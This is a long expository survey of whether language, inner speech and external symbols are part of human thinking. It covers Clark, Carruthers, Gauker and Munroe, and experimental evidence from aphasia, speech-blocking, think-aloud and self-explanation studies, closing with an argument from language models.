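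The examples do show that a symbol's content needn't have existed first in anyone's head. That is a problem for Fodor's account, in which people use public expressions to convey thoughts they can already have. The point is less helpful with everyday words. Vold and Schlimm say their argument doesn't defend Otto's notebook. It doesn't apply to the sign at the bridge either, because people could think that a bridge was closed before anyone painted the sign.

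### Words as objects to think with

Clark has a different reason for thinking that words can be parts of thinking, one that doesn't depend on where they get their content. He rejects what he calls the *translation view*, which holds that words affect thinking only by being converted into the inner code we think in. Fodor held a version of this view, and so does Paul Churchland, who thinks that the inner code is a rich pattern of activity in a neural network and that sentences capture only a little of it. In both versions, a person who has understood a sentence no longer needs the words.

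Clark compares words to a spade. A gardener's body doesn't contain a copy of what the spade does, and digging depends on both. Words activate things in the brain, but they are also objects that a person can attend to, remember and rearrange, and Clark thinks this is part of how they contribute to thinking.

Two of his examples are experiments with chimpanzees. In one, Sheba, who had learned numerals, sat with another chimpanzee in front of two plates of treats. Whichever plate Sheba pointed to went to the other animal. She kept pointing to the larger pile and visibly hated the result. When the experimenters covered the treats and put numerals on the covers, she pointed to the smaller number and got more treats. The researchers think the numerals didn't trigger her urge to point at the bigger pile because they don't look like food.

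In the other experiment, chimpanzees learned to associate one plastic shape with pairs of identical objects and another shape with pairs of different objects. They could then judge whether two pairs showed the same relation. For instance, two cups don't match a cup and a shoe, because the objects in the first pair are the same and those in the second are different. Chimpanzees without the training couldn't do this. The researchers suggest that the trained animals recalled the shape for each pair and compared the shapes, which is easier than comparing the relations themselves.

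These results support the claim that symbols give a mind new things to work on. They don't show that the symbols are part of the animals' thinking, because a numeral on a cover could help only by keeping a distracting sight out of the way. The recalled shapes are better evidence that symbols can be part of thinking, since the chimpanzee would solve the problem by comparing them, but the researchers inferred the recall from what the animals could do.

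Clark's boldest claim is that a number word, or an image of it, is part of a thought such as "98 is one more than 97". Most people can picture two things but have no distinct picture of 98 things. He suggests that the thought combines an image of the number word, the knowledge that each number word names a different quantity, and a rough sense of where 98 lies, such as just less than halfway between 1 and 200. If so, there may be no further inner symbol that means exactly 98.

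This gives Clark an answer to critics of the extended mind, who often argue that either a symbol is merely an input to thinking, or the brain translates it into something else, which then does the thinking. In Clark's example, neither is true of the word, because the brain uses it without having a full replacement for it. Clark also rejects the objection that the word and the sense of quantity could work together only if the brain first put both into a common code. He replies that the brain's two visual pathways seem to use very different kinds of representation and still guide action together.

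Clark also looked for a working model, and the nearest he found was a simulation by Robert Clowes and Anthony Morse. They evolved simple neural networks to move shapes up, down, left or right in response to command words. Networks that received each command but couldn't replay it never mastered all four tasks, because improving at one made them worse at another. Those that constantly replayed the command did better, and those that could switch the replay on and off did best. The first group also had a memory, so memory alone doesn't explain the difference. But a replayed signal in a small network is very different from a thought about 98, and Clark calls his own explanation of the result speculation.

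A defender of translation can still say that the brain has a symbol for exactly 98, acquired by learning to count. Clark has no direct evidence against such a symbol, but he argues that we don't need it to explain what people do. How much this matters depends on what the brain is like before it learns a language. Fodor allowed that Mentalese might co-opt some public number words, but he thought that nothing essential is lost if we assume that all thought is in Mentalese. For those who doubt that the brain contains anything like sentences, borrowed words could explain a great deal. Dupre, in *Public language, private language, and subsymbolic theories of mind*, describes the idea that public symbols augment such a mind as a potential solution to the long-standing problem that language seems essentially symbolic.

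In the example of 98, the word is an image in the person's head. Clark sees no reason to insist that it be in the head, and thinks that diagrams and written text could be parts of thoughts in the same way. The claim about written text needs a further argument, because someone who reads "98" on a page may also form an image of it, and that image could do everything that Clark says the word does.

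## Inner speech as expression, aid or thought

Someone multiplying 47 by 36 in her head might silently say "fourteen hundred and ten". The words are in English and, like spoken words, can have an accent or a rising tone. Some inner speech is in full sentences and some is in fragments, such as "Here!" when someone finds her keys. In the 1990s the psychologist Russell Hurlburt gave people a device that beeped at random moments and asked them to note what was in their minds. The philosopher Peter Carruthers, in *Conscious thinking*, reports that all of them described some inner speech, along with pictures, feelings and thoughts without words.

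Inner speech is a useful test case because it happens inside the head, so its location cannot be a reason to exclude it from thinking. If silent words are never part of thinking, that must be because of what they are or what they do.

### Words or images of words

A person can tell that "lie" and "fly" rhyme by saying them silently, although they end in different letters. The philosopher Peter Langland-Hassan concludes in *Are there Words in My Head?* that inner speech represents how words sound. But imagining a car horn does not put a horn in a person's head, and by the same reasoning, silently saying "lie" represents a word without producing it.

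According to Daniel Gregory, philosophers have reached a consensus that inner speech is real speech and differs from talking aloud only in volume. Gregory once defended this view but no longer holds it. One of his arguments compared inner speech with acting. An actor's lines on stage represent what somebody might say, whereas the same actor chatting afterwards is simply talking. Imagining oneself giving a lecture seems like the performance, and silently telling oneself to hurry up seems like the chat.

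Perhaps inner speech can both represent words and contain them. Gregory and Daniel Stoljar point out that a photograph of the Hollywood sign is a picture of a word and also contains that word, which can be read in it. Langland-Hassan replies that this works only because the photograph reproduces the shapes of the letters. A photograph taken from directly above would show nine bars, so it would still be a picture of the sign but wouldn't contain the word. Inner speech would have to reproduce the sound of a spoken word to contain it in the same way, but inner speech is silent.

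The philosopher Wade Munroe has a theory on which a word can be silent and still be a word. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, his theory counts something as an instance of a word if the speaker's knowledge of that word guided its production. Langland-Hassan is wary of inferring too much from similarities in how people produce inner and outer speech. Someone can get better at catching frisbees by imagining catches, even though imagining a catch involves no actual frisbee.

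This dispute matters less for thinking than one might expect, because inner speech could be part of thinking even if it contains only images of words. Munroe (2023), in *What's So Special About Reasoning?*, describes people who calculate with an imagined abacus. They picture the beads and move them by the rules they learned on a real one. No real beads are involved, but moving the imagined ones is how they do the sum. So an image of a symbol can be part of thinking without being a symbol itself.

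### Putting a thought into words

The psychologist Willem Levelt said that speaking starts with a *message*, the content the speaker wants to convey. The message is made of concepts and isn't yet in any language. The speaker then finds words and a grammatical form for it, works out how they sound, and moves her lips and tongue. Munroe, in *Inner Speech, Speech Acts, and the Metaphysics of Language*, says people plan inner speech in much the same way but suppress the movements. If Levelt's model applies to inner speech, someone who silently says "fourteen hundred and ten" has already had the thought, and the words express it.

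The language of thought fits this account, because the message could be a sentence of Mentalese. The linguist Ray Jackendoff holds a similar view. He thinks that thought is always unconscious, and that the voice in the head is a string of sounds linked to it. In his view, the voice makes us aware that we are thinking, but understanding happens in the unconscious thought.

The wordless thoughts in Hurlburt's studies give this account some support. Fernando Martínez-Manrique and Agustín Vicente suggest that these thoughts occur when a person forms a message and then abandons the sentence before giving it any sound. However, the message needn't be complete before the wording begins. José Luis Bermúdez thinks that finding the words for a thought can help to form it by making it more precise, though the thought remains distinct from the sentence that expresses it.

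### Talking oneself through a task

Young children often talk aloud to themselves. The Soviet psychologist Lev Vygotsky argued in the 1930s that this talk gradually turns into silent inner speech. A child whose father tells her to find the corner pieces of a jigsaw first might later say "corners first" aloud when alone, and eventually say it silently. Several philosophers have drawn on Vygotsky to argue that people use inner speech to direct their own attention, much as they use ordinary speech to direct other people's. Gregory has questioned Vygotsky's evidence about how inner speech develops, but inner speech could help with attention however it began.

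Inner speech also helps people remember things for a short time. In Alan Baddeley's model of *working memory*, the mental workspace for information in current use, a person can keep a few words or numbers available by silently repeating them. Baddeley calls this the *phonological loop*. Someone who repeats "fourteen hundred and ten" while she works out 47 × 6 is using the loop instead of writing the number down.

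People who think inner speech only expresses thoughts can accept most of this. On their view, a person puts a result into words and then uses the words to remember it. Vygotsky may have held a stronger view, since Carruthers lists him among those who think language is involved in thought itself.

### Carruthers's argument from conscious thinking

In the 1990s Carruthers argued that silent sentences are constitutive parts of some of our thoughts. He limited the claim to conscious thoughts that a person could report with a "that" clause, such as the thought that the tunnel is free. He agreed that someone can work out how to fit boxes into a car by picturing them, without using words. In outline, the argument is:

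1. A thought is conscious only if the thinker knows of it directly, without interpreting herself as she would interpret another person.
2. If inner speech only expresses thoughts, she knows of those thoughts by interpreting the words.
3. She also has to interpret herself to know of thoughts that she hasn't put into words.
4. So if thoughts of this kind are ever conscious, sentences must be constitutive parts of them.
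5. Thoughts of this kind are sometimes conscious.
6. So sentences are constitutive parts of some conscious thoughts.

In support of (2), Carruthers gives the example of someone who silently says "I just have time to get to the bank". The sentence could be about money or a river. If it only gave her access to a separate thought, she would have to work out which thought it was from clues such as the absence of any river nearby. She would do this too quickly to notice, but she would still be in much the same position as someone listening to her.

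To support (3), Carruthers relies on experiments in which people confidently give wrong explanations for their own behaviour. When people choose from a row of identical shirts, for instance, they tend to choose one on the right and then say they liked its quality or colour. These experiments show that people can be wrong about why they made a choice, but they are weaker evidence that people never know directly what they are thinking.

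Carruthers agrees that inner speech needs interpreting on his view too, but says the timing of the interpretation matters. If inner speech only expresses thought, the thought can influence the thinker's reasoning and decisions before she interprets any words. On Carruthers's view, it is the interpreted sentence that influences them. For example, someone decides to walk to work because she silently says, "The world is getting warmer, so I must use less fuel."

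For Carruthers, the sentence is part of the thought only if it leads to her decision without first causing some other event with the same content in another code. It isn't enough for the sentence to be a necessary step towards the decision, because she might need it to find out what she thinks, and then reason from that thought.

He later gave up (5), and now holds that thoughts of this kind are always unconscious and that inner speech expresses them. The original argument left this option open, because it supports only the claim that either sentences are parts of our conscious thoughts or we have no such thoughts. He defends the later view with evidence that people are often wrong about their own beliefs and desires. He also stresses that introspection can't reveal what code a thought is in. A person may seem to be thinking in English when her brain has attached a Mentalese meaning to the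 sound of an English sentence. Her inner speech is then one piece of evidence about what she thinks, like her lingering over a particular box of cereal.

His change of mind doesn't settle whether inner speech can be part of reasoning. The argument depended on a strict view of what makes a thought conscious. A sentence could contribute to someone's reasoning even if she had to interpret it, and even if the thoughts before and after it were unconscious.

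### Gauker on concepts as words

Christopher Gauker claims that inner speech is the medium of all conceptual thought, meaning all thought that sorts things into kinds. Briscoe (2014), in a review of Gauker's *Words and Images*, explains that for Gauker concepts are words and phrases in use. On this view, to judge that an animal is a dog is to assert, aloud or silently, that it is a dog, and the sentence does not express an earlier thought in another code.

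Gauker thinks that minds without language work with images, including perceptions and memories, which they arrange by similarity. Images of dogs are closer to each other than to images of cats, but no boundary separates the dogs from everything else. A squirrel can judge in this way whether a branch is close enough to jump to. Gauker believes that other animals think only in images and that people do much of their thinking this way too.

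He thinks that inner speech consists of certain silent events in the brain that are instances of English words, and that the voice in the head is an image of those events which wrongly represents them as having a sound. This avoids the problem of how an image of a word could be a word, but leaves it unclear how the silent events differ from symbols in an inner code that people acquire by learning English. Langland-Hassan, in *From Introspection to Essence*, rejects this separation of inner speech from sound, at least for adults with ordinary speech and hearing, and holds that their inner speech always has a component related to sound.

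Two examples challenge the claim that concepts require words. Briscoe suggests that whether a squirrel stores something may depend on how closely it resembles a remembered acorn, which would make the squirrel sensitive to a kind without having a word for it. The review of *Words and Images* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews adds that people perceiving speech treat many slightly different sounds as the same *r*. Neither example proves that there are concepts without words, but both weaken the case that sorting things into kinds requires language. Both reviewers also complain that Gauker describes what a competent speaker can do without properly explaining how a child learns to do it.

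Munroe holds in *Talking to Ourselves* that we rely on language for certain abstract concepts, such as exact whole numbers, but he doesn't think that all conceptual thought is inner speech.

### The carried digit

Suppose someone multiplies 78 by 8 in her head. Eight eights are 64, so she keeps the 4 and carries the 6. She silently repeats "six" while she works out that seven eights are 56. Then she adds the 6 to get 62, which makes the answer 624. Munroe uses this sort of case to argue that inner speech can be more than a convenience:

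1. She has to keep the 6 in working memory until she needs it.
2. Working memory holds only sensory representations, so it holds the sound of "six" and not the number.
3. She can't add a sound to 56, so she has to interpret it as the word for six.
4. So the silent word, and her interpretation of it, are essential to her reasoning.

The argument depends on premise (2), which comes from Baddeley's model. If working memory could hold the number itself, repeating the word might just make the number easier to remember. The word is also essential only to this way of doing the sum, since she could have pictured the numeral 6 or held up six fingers instead.

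Even if the word is essential, it might not be part of the reasoning, and the Stanford Encyclopedia notes that Munroe himself doesn't conclude from this argument that it is. But if she slipped from "six" to "five", the error would carry through to her answer, as the smudge on the page did, and make it 614.

Carruthers's test raises a further difficulty. If interpreting "six" produces a Mentalese symbol for six, and she adds that symbol to 56, then the word was only an aid and she did the adding in Mentalese. Munroe would deny that she has any such symbol. In *What's So Special About Reasoning?* he argues that people have no inborn way to represent exact numbers above about three or four, and that learning number words doesn't give them one separate from the words themselves. His evidence includes experiments with people who lack number words or are temporarily unable to use them. If he is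 right, interpreting the sound just means using it as a number word, for example by going from "fifty-six" and "six" to "sixty-two" as she learned to do at school.

Another answer doesn't depend on those experiments. Carruthers designed his test to show when a sentence is itself a thought, which is a stricter requirement than being part of a process of thinking. A computer may have to decompress a stored number before using it, but storing the number is still part of the computation. Similarly, the silent "six" could be part of her calculation even if she has to convert it into another code before she adds.

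The carried digit also bears on the argument from borrowed meaning. An image of the word "six" may represent a sound without relying on convention, as Adams and Aizawa suggest about mental images of words. But it stands for a number only because English speakers use that sound for six, and the addition needs the number. So if the silent word is part of the calculation, it contributes conventional content. A defender of the strong demand could reply that the image still has some underived content, about a sound. That would meet the demand as stated, but this content plays no part in the addition.

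Munroe (2023) goes further in *Thinking through talking to yourself*, arguing that a silent sentence can be a judgement. If someone is calculating and "six hundred and twenty-four" comes to her with enough confidence, she stops and announces the answer, which is what a judgement would lead her to do. If it comes with doubt, she checks. On this view, the silent sentence acts as her conclusion, and she doesn't need a separate judgement behind it.

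Munroe also extends the argument to objects outside the mind. He imagines someone who makes a mistake on a real abacus, but then a gust of wind happens to push the beads into the correct position. She gets the right answer by luck, so her belief isn't rational. The same would be true if the abacus were imagined and a lapse of memory happened to correct her mistake. He concludes that moving real beads is part of the process by which she forms her belief, although he reserves the word "reasoning" for what happens in the mind. His opponents can reply that the process includes only her perception of the beads.

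### Sounds, ambiguity and the choice of words

The example of the carried digit works only if a sound can contribute a meaning, and Langland-Hassan has raised a problem about how it could. The sound of "six" and the number six are different things, connected only by convention. If mental states are distinguished by what they represent, then one state seems to represent the sound and another the number. It would then be natural to call the first inner speech and the second the thought.

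Carruthers replies that the brain can combine a sound and its meaning in one record, much as it combines the colour and shape of an object we see. Munroe suggests that a single state could represent an utterance as having both a certain sound and a certain meaning. These replies may explain how inner speech can be about numbers and not just noises. But they don't show that the words are part of the thinking, because the part of the record that carries the meaning could still be in Mentalese. If Langland-Hassan is right that there are two states, the one that represents the sound could still be part of the reasoning, since the person used it to keep the 6.

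Sentences are also ambiguous in ways that thoughts don't seem to be. Vicente and Martínez-Manrique use the example "Jane's cup is full". The cup could be one Jane owns, is using or wants, and it could be full of tea or coins. Someone who silently says the sentence usually knows which she means, so her thought seems to include something the words leave out. They use the example against Bermúdez's view that we become aware of our thoughts through sentences, but it also counts against the view that the sentences are the thoughts.

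Carruthers replied in the 1990s that silent sentences come already interpreted. A person hears meaning in them, as she does when someone else speaks. But the words alone can't supply that interpretation, so they are at most part of the thought. Carruthers can accept this, because he claimed only that sentences partly constitute conscious thinking. It is harder for Gauker to accept, though he could say that the person also has an image of a particular cup. The problem is less serious in arithmetic, where "six" and "fifty-six" leave little doubt about which number the thinker means.

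If silent words are thoughts, there is also the question of what determines which words occur. In Levelt's model, the message does. Without a message, the thinker might seem to need another silent sentence to plan the first, and another to plan that one. Munroe points out that people use inner speech to plan what they will say aloud, but don't use "inner-inner speech" to plan inner speech. So something other than inner speech must produce the words.

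A sentence in inner speech may not need a thought with the same content to produce it. Keith Frankish imagines someone deciding whether to go to a party with colleagues. She silently asks herself "What will it be like?", which prompts memories of earlier parties. These lead her to say "Henry will probably be there", and she finds Henry annoying. Then she says "I can't face that; I won't go". Automatic processes produce each sentence, and each sentence gives those processes something new to work on. Frankish thinks her last sentence can be a commitment she makes by saying it to herself, rather than a report of a decision she had already made.

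Gauker answers that images guide the choice of words. Roughly, a person is ready to say "That's a dog" when what she sees is more like the scenes in which she has heard that sentence than like those in which she has heard "That's not a dog". Gauker admits he has no evidence that the mind works this way. But a defender of Levelt's model also has to explain what produces the message. If a message needn't come from an earlier message with the same content, a silent sentence needn't come from one either. Someone who learned her multiplication tables by reciting them may silently say "seven eights are fifty-six" without first thinking it wordlessly.

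## What experiments show about words in human thinking

A person doing arithmetic who remembers a carried 6 by silently repeating "six" could hold up six fingers instead. Philosophers disagree about whether the word is part of her thinking, but psychologists can at least test what difference it makes. They have studied people who lost most of their language, and they have stopped other people from talking to themselves or asked them to talk more.

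### Arithmetic and logic with little language

Aphasia is a loss of language caused by brain damage, usually a stroke. Varley, Klessinger and colleagues (2005), in *Agrammatic but numerate*, tested three men with profound aphasia. In one test, each man heard a sentence such as "The man killed the lion" and had to choose between a picture of that event and a picture of the lion killing the man. None did better than chance.

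Order matters in arithmetic too, since 59 − 13 isn't the same as 13 − 59. The men got at least 35 out of 40 such subtractions right. They also solved most of the problems with brackets, such as 36 ÷ (3 × 2), where working from left to right would give 24 instead of 6.

| Test | S.A. | S.O. | P.R. |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spoken sentences (chance is 50) | 49/100 | 32/100 | 38/100 |
| Addition | 19/20 | 16/20 | 20/20 |
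| Subtraction | 19/20 | 19/20 | 19/20 |
| Multiplication | 19/20 | 13/20 | 17/20 |
| Division | 19/20 | 11/20 | 16/20 |
| Brackets | 45/64 | 52/64 | 43/64 |

Number words weren't much help to them either. When S.O. saw a group of counters, he could write the correct number word only 14 per cent of the time, but he always wrote the correct numeral. P.R. could say number words, but only by counting up from one until he reached the right word, so he couldn't name zero.

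This is strong evidence that people can calculate without sentences, and probably without number words. But the problems were in numerals, and the men could use pencil and paper to record intermediate steps. The numeral 6 gets its meaning by convention, just as the word "six" does, so the results don't show that people can do this arithmetic without conventional symbols.

Other patients have lost more of their arithmetic. *The residual calculation abilities of a patient with severe aphasia* describes a woman who could still add and subtract fairly well but had great difficulty multiplying and dividing. *The componential nature of arithmetical cognition* mentions a patient with aphasia who was very poor at recalling arithmetical facts but excellent at working them out from other facts, as one might get 7 × 8 by adding 7 to 7 × 7. These cases fit the idea that many people store multiplication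 tables as strings of words. But S.A. and P.R. kept most of their multiplication, so words can't be the only way to store the tables.

The evidence about logic is similar. Kean, Fung and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence from formal logical reasoning*, tested S.A. again, and G.S., another man with profound aphasia. The men had to discover rules from examples. If 5 7 becomes 7 5 7, for instance, the rule might be to put a copy of the last number at the front. S.A. found 19 of 25 rules and G.S. found 39 of 40, scores about as good as those of 40 people without brain damage. On a test of patterns in shapes, both men scored well above the average for their age.

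Kean and colleagues also scanned the brains of 23 healthy adults while they judged short arguments. An easy one said that if the block is large, it isn't yellow, and that it is large, so it isn't yellow. A harder one began with the same premise but said that the block is yellow, so it isn't large. The brain's language areas responded strongly to both kinds, as expected when people read sentences, but no more strongly to the harder arguments. Other areas did respond more to the harder ones. This suggests that people used the language areas to understand the sentences and other areas to do the extra reasoning.

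Brain scans show which areas are active during a task, but not whether a person needs them to do it. In *Dissociating Language and Thought in Human Reasoning*, Coetzee and colleagues (2023) used magnetic stimulation to temporarily inhibit part of Broca's area, which helps process grammar. People got worse at a grammar task but not at deductive reasoning. When the researchers inhibited a different area, deduction got worse instead, but the drop was not statistically significant.

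### Patients who reason badly

Larger studies have found that people with aphasia often do worse at reasoning. *Impaired reasoning and problem-solving in individuals with language impairment due to aphasia* (Baldo, Paulraj and colleagues, 2015) compared 37 stroke patients who had aphasia with 23 who didn't, all with damage on the left side of the brain. When they had to arrange pictures into a story, the patients with aphasia scored 34.8 per cent on average and the others 60.8 per cent. The two groups were about equally good at matching faces, which requires little reasoning.

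The patients with aphasia also had much more brain damage, an average of 136 cubic centimetres against 32. Baldo and colleagues adjusted for this statistically, but Kean and colleagues point out that language areas lie close to areas that do other things, and a stroke can damage both. If so, the location of the damage matters more than the total amount. One man who reasons well with hardly any grammar is therefore better evidence about what reasoning requires than a difference between group averages.

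But the averages could still mean that language helps. Baldo and colleagues suggest that people use inner speech to keep track of a problem, which would make words an aid to thinking, or perhaps an optional part of it. S.A. had lived with aphasia for more than twenty years by the time of the later tests, and he may have found other ways to do what he once did in words. We therefore can't infer from his success how he reasoned before his illness.

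Healthy people sometimes use their language areas for tasks that don't require them. In *The Language Network Is Recruited but Not Required for Nonverbal Event Semantics* (2021), Anna Ivanova and colleagues asked people whether the events in simple drawings were plausible. Their language areas responded to the drawings, though less than to sentences about the same events. Two men with very severe aphasia, S.A. and P.R., judged the drawings nearly as well as healthy people.

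### A tool for communication

Fedorenko, Piantadosi and Gibson (2024), in *Language is primarily a tool for communication rather than thought*, bring much of this evidence together. They argue that language is neither necessary nor sufficient for thought:

1. If a kind of thinking requires language, people without language can't do it, and the brain's language areas are active when other people do it.
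2. Some people with severe aphasia can do every kind of thinking that researchers have tested, and the language areas are largely inactive during such tasks.
3. So none of these kinds of thinking requires language.
4. Some people speak well but have serious difficulty with reasoning.
5. So having language isn't enough for being able to think.

Ivanova's drawings don't fit easily with the part of (2) about brain scans, but they don't conflict with the part about aphasia, which matters most for (3).

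They then argue that languages appear to be shaped for communication. Common words tend to be short. In 37 languages, words that belong together in a sentence are closer than they would be in random order, which makes sentences easier to produce and understand. Many words are ambiguous, which saves effort when the listener can tell the meaning from context.

Fedorenko and colleagues admit that some of these features could have other explanations. Even if language is mainly for communication, people can also think with it, just as they can do sums on fingers that evolved for gripping. The philosopher Guy Dove made a similar objection in The New York Times (2024). He said that people thinking about democracy might rehearse conversations about it, and that language can improve thought without being necessary for it.

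Fedorenko and colleagues distinguish the claim that language is necessary for thought from the claim that it facilitates thought, and they call the evidence for facilitation complex and controversial. They accept that someone can reduce the sight of nine objects to the word "nine", but add that the numeral 9 would do as well and doesn't engage the language areas. Kean and colleagues say that words, digits and diagrams can all help by storing the intermediate results of a computation outside it, as the pencilled 1410 does in long multiplication. They count this as help, but their experiments don't show whether a stored result aids the computation or is part of it.

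Adams (2020), in *Global aphasia and the language of thought*, takes the research on aphasia as evidence for Fodor's inner code. The research shows that people can think without much English, but it doesn't follow that they think in some other language. Kean and colleagues also favour such a code, but they list mental models and remembered patterns as alternatives.

### Keeping the voice busy

To find out whether healthy people use inner speech for a task, researchers often have them say something else while they do it. In 1999 Linda Hermer-Vazquez, Elizabeth Spelke and Alla Katsnelson used this method in a small rectangular room with one blue wall. A person watched the experimenter hide something in a corner, then turned around with eyes closed until disoriented. The room's shape narrows the search to two diagonally opposite corners, because each has a long wall on the same side, and the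 blue wall shows which corner is right.

Adults normally went to the correct corner. But when they had to repeat a recorded passage aloud as they heard it, they chose the opposite corner about as often as the correct one, as young children and rats had done in earlier experiments. Clapping along to a rhythm didn't have this effect. The researchers concluded that people need language to combine the shape of the room with the colour of the wall, in a thought such as "it's left of the blue wall". If they were right, people couldn't have such a thought without words.

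Later experiments make this unlikely. Kristin Ratliff and Nora Newcombe (2008) got the original result when people didn't know what the task would be, but not when they had clear instructions. In a larger room, people used the blue wall even while repeating speech. A spatial task without talking also interfered at least as much as the talking did. Valeria Anna Sovrano and colleagues showed in 2002 that fish, too, can use a blue wall to find the right corner. The evidence still shows that talking can distract people from a useful landmark in a small room.

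Kean and colleagues say a better experiment would need a silent task that is as hard as the talking task but does less harm to the reasoning. The silent task should also disrupt some other activity, to show that it is demanding. They add that repeating syllables mostly occupies the brain areas that control and perceive speech, not those that handle grammar and the meanings of words.

Inner speech has a clearer role when people need to remind themselves what to do. Michael Emerson and Akira Miyake (2003) gave people lists of sums and asked them to alternate between adding and subtracting. Repeating something irrelevant aloud made switching much slower, while tapping a foot didn't. The effect was smaller when the page showed a plus or minus sign next to each sum. It seems that people had been silently saying something like "plus" and "minus" to remind themselves, and that a printed sign could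 serve as the reminder instead.

In 2023 Johanne Nedergaard, Mikkel Wallentin and Gary Lupyan reviewed 101 studies of this type. They found that inner speech probably helps people remember things that have names, keep to a task and do mental arithmetic. They found less evidence that it helps with reasoning about visual details or about what other people believe. So blocking speech makes some tasks harder, and the silent "six" is likely to be useful. But this doesn't show whether the word is part of the person's thinking or only an aid to it, and the same is true of taking away someone's paper.

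### How often people talk to themselves

Russell Hurlburt's beeper, which earlier studies used to show that people sometimes think in words, can also be used to measure how often they do. In 2008 Christopher Heavey and Hurlburt collected ten moments of experience from each of 30 students. They interviewed the students closely about each moment, partly to teach them to describe what was in their minds just before the beep rather than what they usually think. Inner speech occurred in about 26 per cent of the moments, with individual students ranging from none to 75 per cent.

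The students spent most of their day not talking to themselves, but presumably they were still thinking. However, random beeps usually come while people are doing ordinary things, so few of the students would have been doing tasks like multiplying two-digit numbers. The method also can't detect unconscious thinking. The results are good evidence that words aren't part of all conscious thought, but they reveal little about what words do when they occur.

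Nedergaard and Lupyan (2024) compared 46 adults who reported very little inner speech with 47 who reported a lot. Those with little inner speech were worse at remembering lists of words and at judging whether the names of two pictured objects rhymed. But they were just as good at switching between tasks, even though blocking inner speech makes most people worse at it. Nedergaard said afterwards that some of them had tapped a different finger for each task, which served the same purpose as the silent words other people use.

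The groups were based on people's own answers to a questionnaire, and Hurlburt has found that people are often wrong about how much they talk to themselves. The psychologist Charles Fernyhough, writing in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, thinks some people probably have no inner speech, but doubts that current methods can identify them.

### Thinking aloud and explaining

Psychologists have often asked people to say their thoughts aloud while solving a problem. This would be a poor way to study thinking if the talking changed it. K. Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon argued in 1980 that the effect depends on what people have to say, and they distinguished three cases:

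- **Voicing words that are already there.** Someone who silently says "carry the 2" just says it aloud.
- **Putting other thoughts into words.** Someone who imagines turning a shape says "now it's upside down". This takes extra time but shouldn't change the order of her thoughts.
- **Explaining.** Someone says why she is doing each step. She may have to think of a reason that she wouldn't otherwise have thought of, so this can change what she does next.

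Mark Fox, Ericsson and Ryan Best combined 94 studies, with nearly 3,500 participants in total, in 2011 to test whether thinking aloud changes how well people perform. It made almost no difference (the correlation was −0.03, statistically indistinguishable from zero). But people who had to describe or explain their thoughts did better than people who worked in silence. Most kinds of talking made people slower.

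The near-zero correlation shows that people can speak their thoughts aloud without disturbing their reasoning, but it doesn't show whether words contribute to thinking. When someone turns a shape in her imagination, the spoken words probably only express the thought. If she was already using silent words, speaking aloud adds only sound, so she would do equally well whether or not the silent words were part of her thinking. To test whether they were, researchers have to take the words away, as in the experiments on blocked speech.

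Explaining a text to oneself can improve learning more than rereading it. In 1994 Michelene Chi and colleagues gave 13- and 14-year-olds a text about blood circulation. Fourteen students had to explain each sentence to themselves after reading it, while ten others read the whole text twice. Scores rose by 32 percentage points among the students who explained and by 22 among the others. The study was small, but in 2018 Kiran Bisra and colleagues combined 69 such comparisons and found an average benefit of about half a standard deviation.

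A student might read that blood flows from the heart to the lungs without being told why. If she has to explain it, she may work out that the blood needs oxygen, which can help her understand the next sentence. The benefit could come from working this out rather than from saying it, and she might have got the same benefit from a diagram. But Joseph Williams, Tania Lombrozo and Bob Rehder (2013) found that explaining made people slower to learn categories with exceptions, because it led them to look for a general pattern that didn't always hold.

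On this evidence, explaining at least helps people reason. It is more plausibly part of the reasoning when a person draws her next conclusion from the sentence she has just spoken, as she might from a line of written working. The studies of self-explanation compare final scores, so they can't show how often this happens.

### Reasons that people give afterwards

An explanation can also come too late to affect the choice it explains. In 1977 Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described asking 52 shoppers to choose the best of four identical pairs of nylon stockings. About 40 per cent chose the pair on the far right and 12 per cent the one on the far left. Nobody mentioned the position. When the researchers asked about it, nearly all the shoppers denied that it could have made a difference and talked about things like the quality of the stockings.

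In another of Nisbett and Wilson's experiments, people memorised word pairs and later answered questions such as naming a detergent. Several of the pairs were linked to particular answers, as "ocean–moon" was to Tide. On average, these pairs doubled the proportion of people who gave the linked answer, from about 10 to 20 per cent. People who named Tide tended to explain their answer by saying that it was the best-known brand or that their mothers used it. Nisbett and Wilson thought that people in such cases guess at the causes of their choices rather than observing them, using the same ideas about what makes people choose things that an onlooker would use.

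The shoppers explained their choice of stockings after making it, so their words can't have been part of choosing. Their explanations also got the cause wrong, though the shoppers may have sincerely believed them. People's reports of their own thinking can still be useful. A shopper might really have thought "these feel softer" before choosing, without knowing that she thought so because the stockings were on the right. Ericsson and Simon therefore relied on what people say while thinking, and were suspicious of theories people offer afterwards about why they did something.

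### Learning from language and thinking in it

Whether people learn an idea through words is a separate question from whether they use words to think with it. Someone who reads that whales breathe air might later see a whale trapped under ice and realise that it is in danger. She learned the fact from a sentence, but she may not have used a sentence to draw the conclusion. Conversely, a child might learn to add by playing with beads and later do sums by talking to herself.

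Much of the best evidence for the importance of language concerns where people get ideas. Lupyan, Gentry and Zettersten argue in *How Important Is Language for Human-Like Intelligence?* (2026) that a vocabulary gives people thousands of useful concepts that others have already worked out. Number words are an example, since almost everyone can learn them but hardly anyone could invent them. They cite a study in which Elizabet Spaepen and colleagues tested deaf adults in Nicaragua who communicated with their own gestures and had no number words. These adults held jobs and used money, but they couldn't reliably match two sets of objects when each set had more than three.

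Deaf people who grow up without access to a sign language have difficulty with spatial reasoning and with understanding what others believe, as Lupyan and colleagues emphasise, but they can still learn mathematics and reason about causes, as Fedorenko and colleagues emphasise. Baldo and colleagues tested a woman called Chelsea, who first encountered language at the age of 32, when she got hearing aids. She did well on several visual tasks but badly on those that required reasoning. This may be partly because, without conversation, she had missed most of what other people could have taught her.

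Some of the evidence from Lupyan and colleagues is about using language while thinking. People with aphasia have trouble seeing that cherries and bricks are alike in being red, and blocking healthy people's speech makes it harder for them to attend to one feature at a time. Lupyan and colleagues also report that hearing a word can help people see an otherwise invisible object. They don't conclude that people see or think in words. A word can make an object easier to see even though seeing isn't a linguistic process. This supports counting words as an aid to thinking, even when they change what a person is able to think.

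Rothschild (2024), in *Language and Thought*, makes a stronger claim on the basis of language models, which he regards as an unplanned experiment in cognitive science:

1. The only AI systems that reason well about many different subjects are those trained on large amounts of natural language.
2. The best explanation is that language leaves out irrelevant detail, which makes it practical to work out what follows from what.
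3. So natural language is a useful medium of thought, at least for present AI systems.
4. This makes it more plausible that language plays a large part in human thought.

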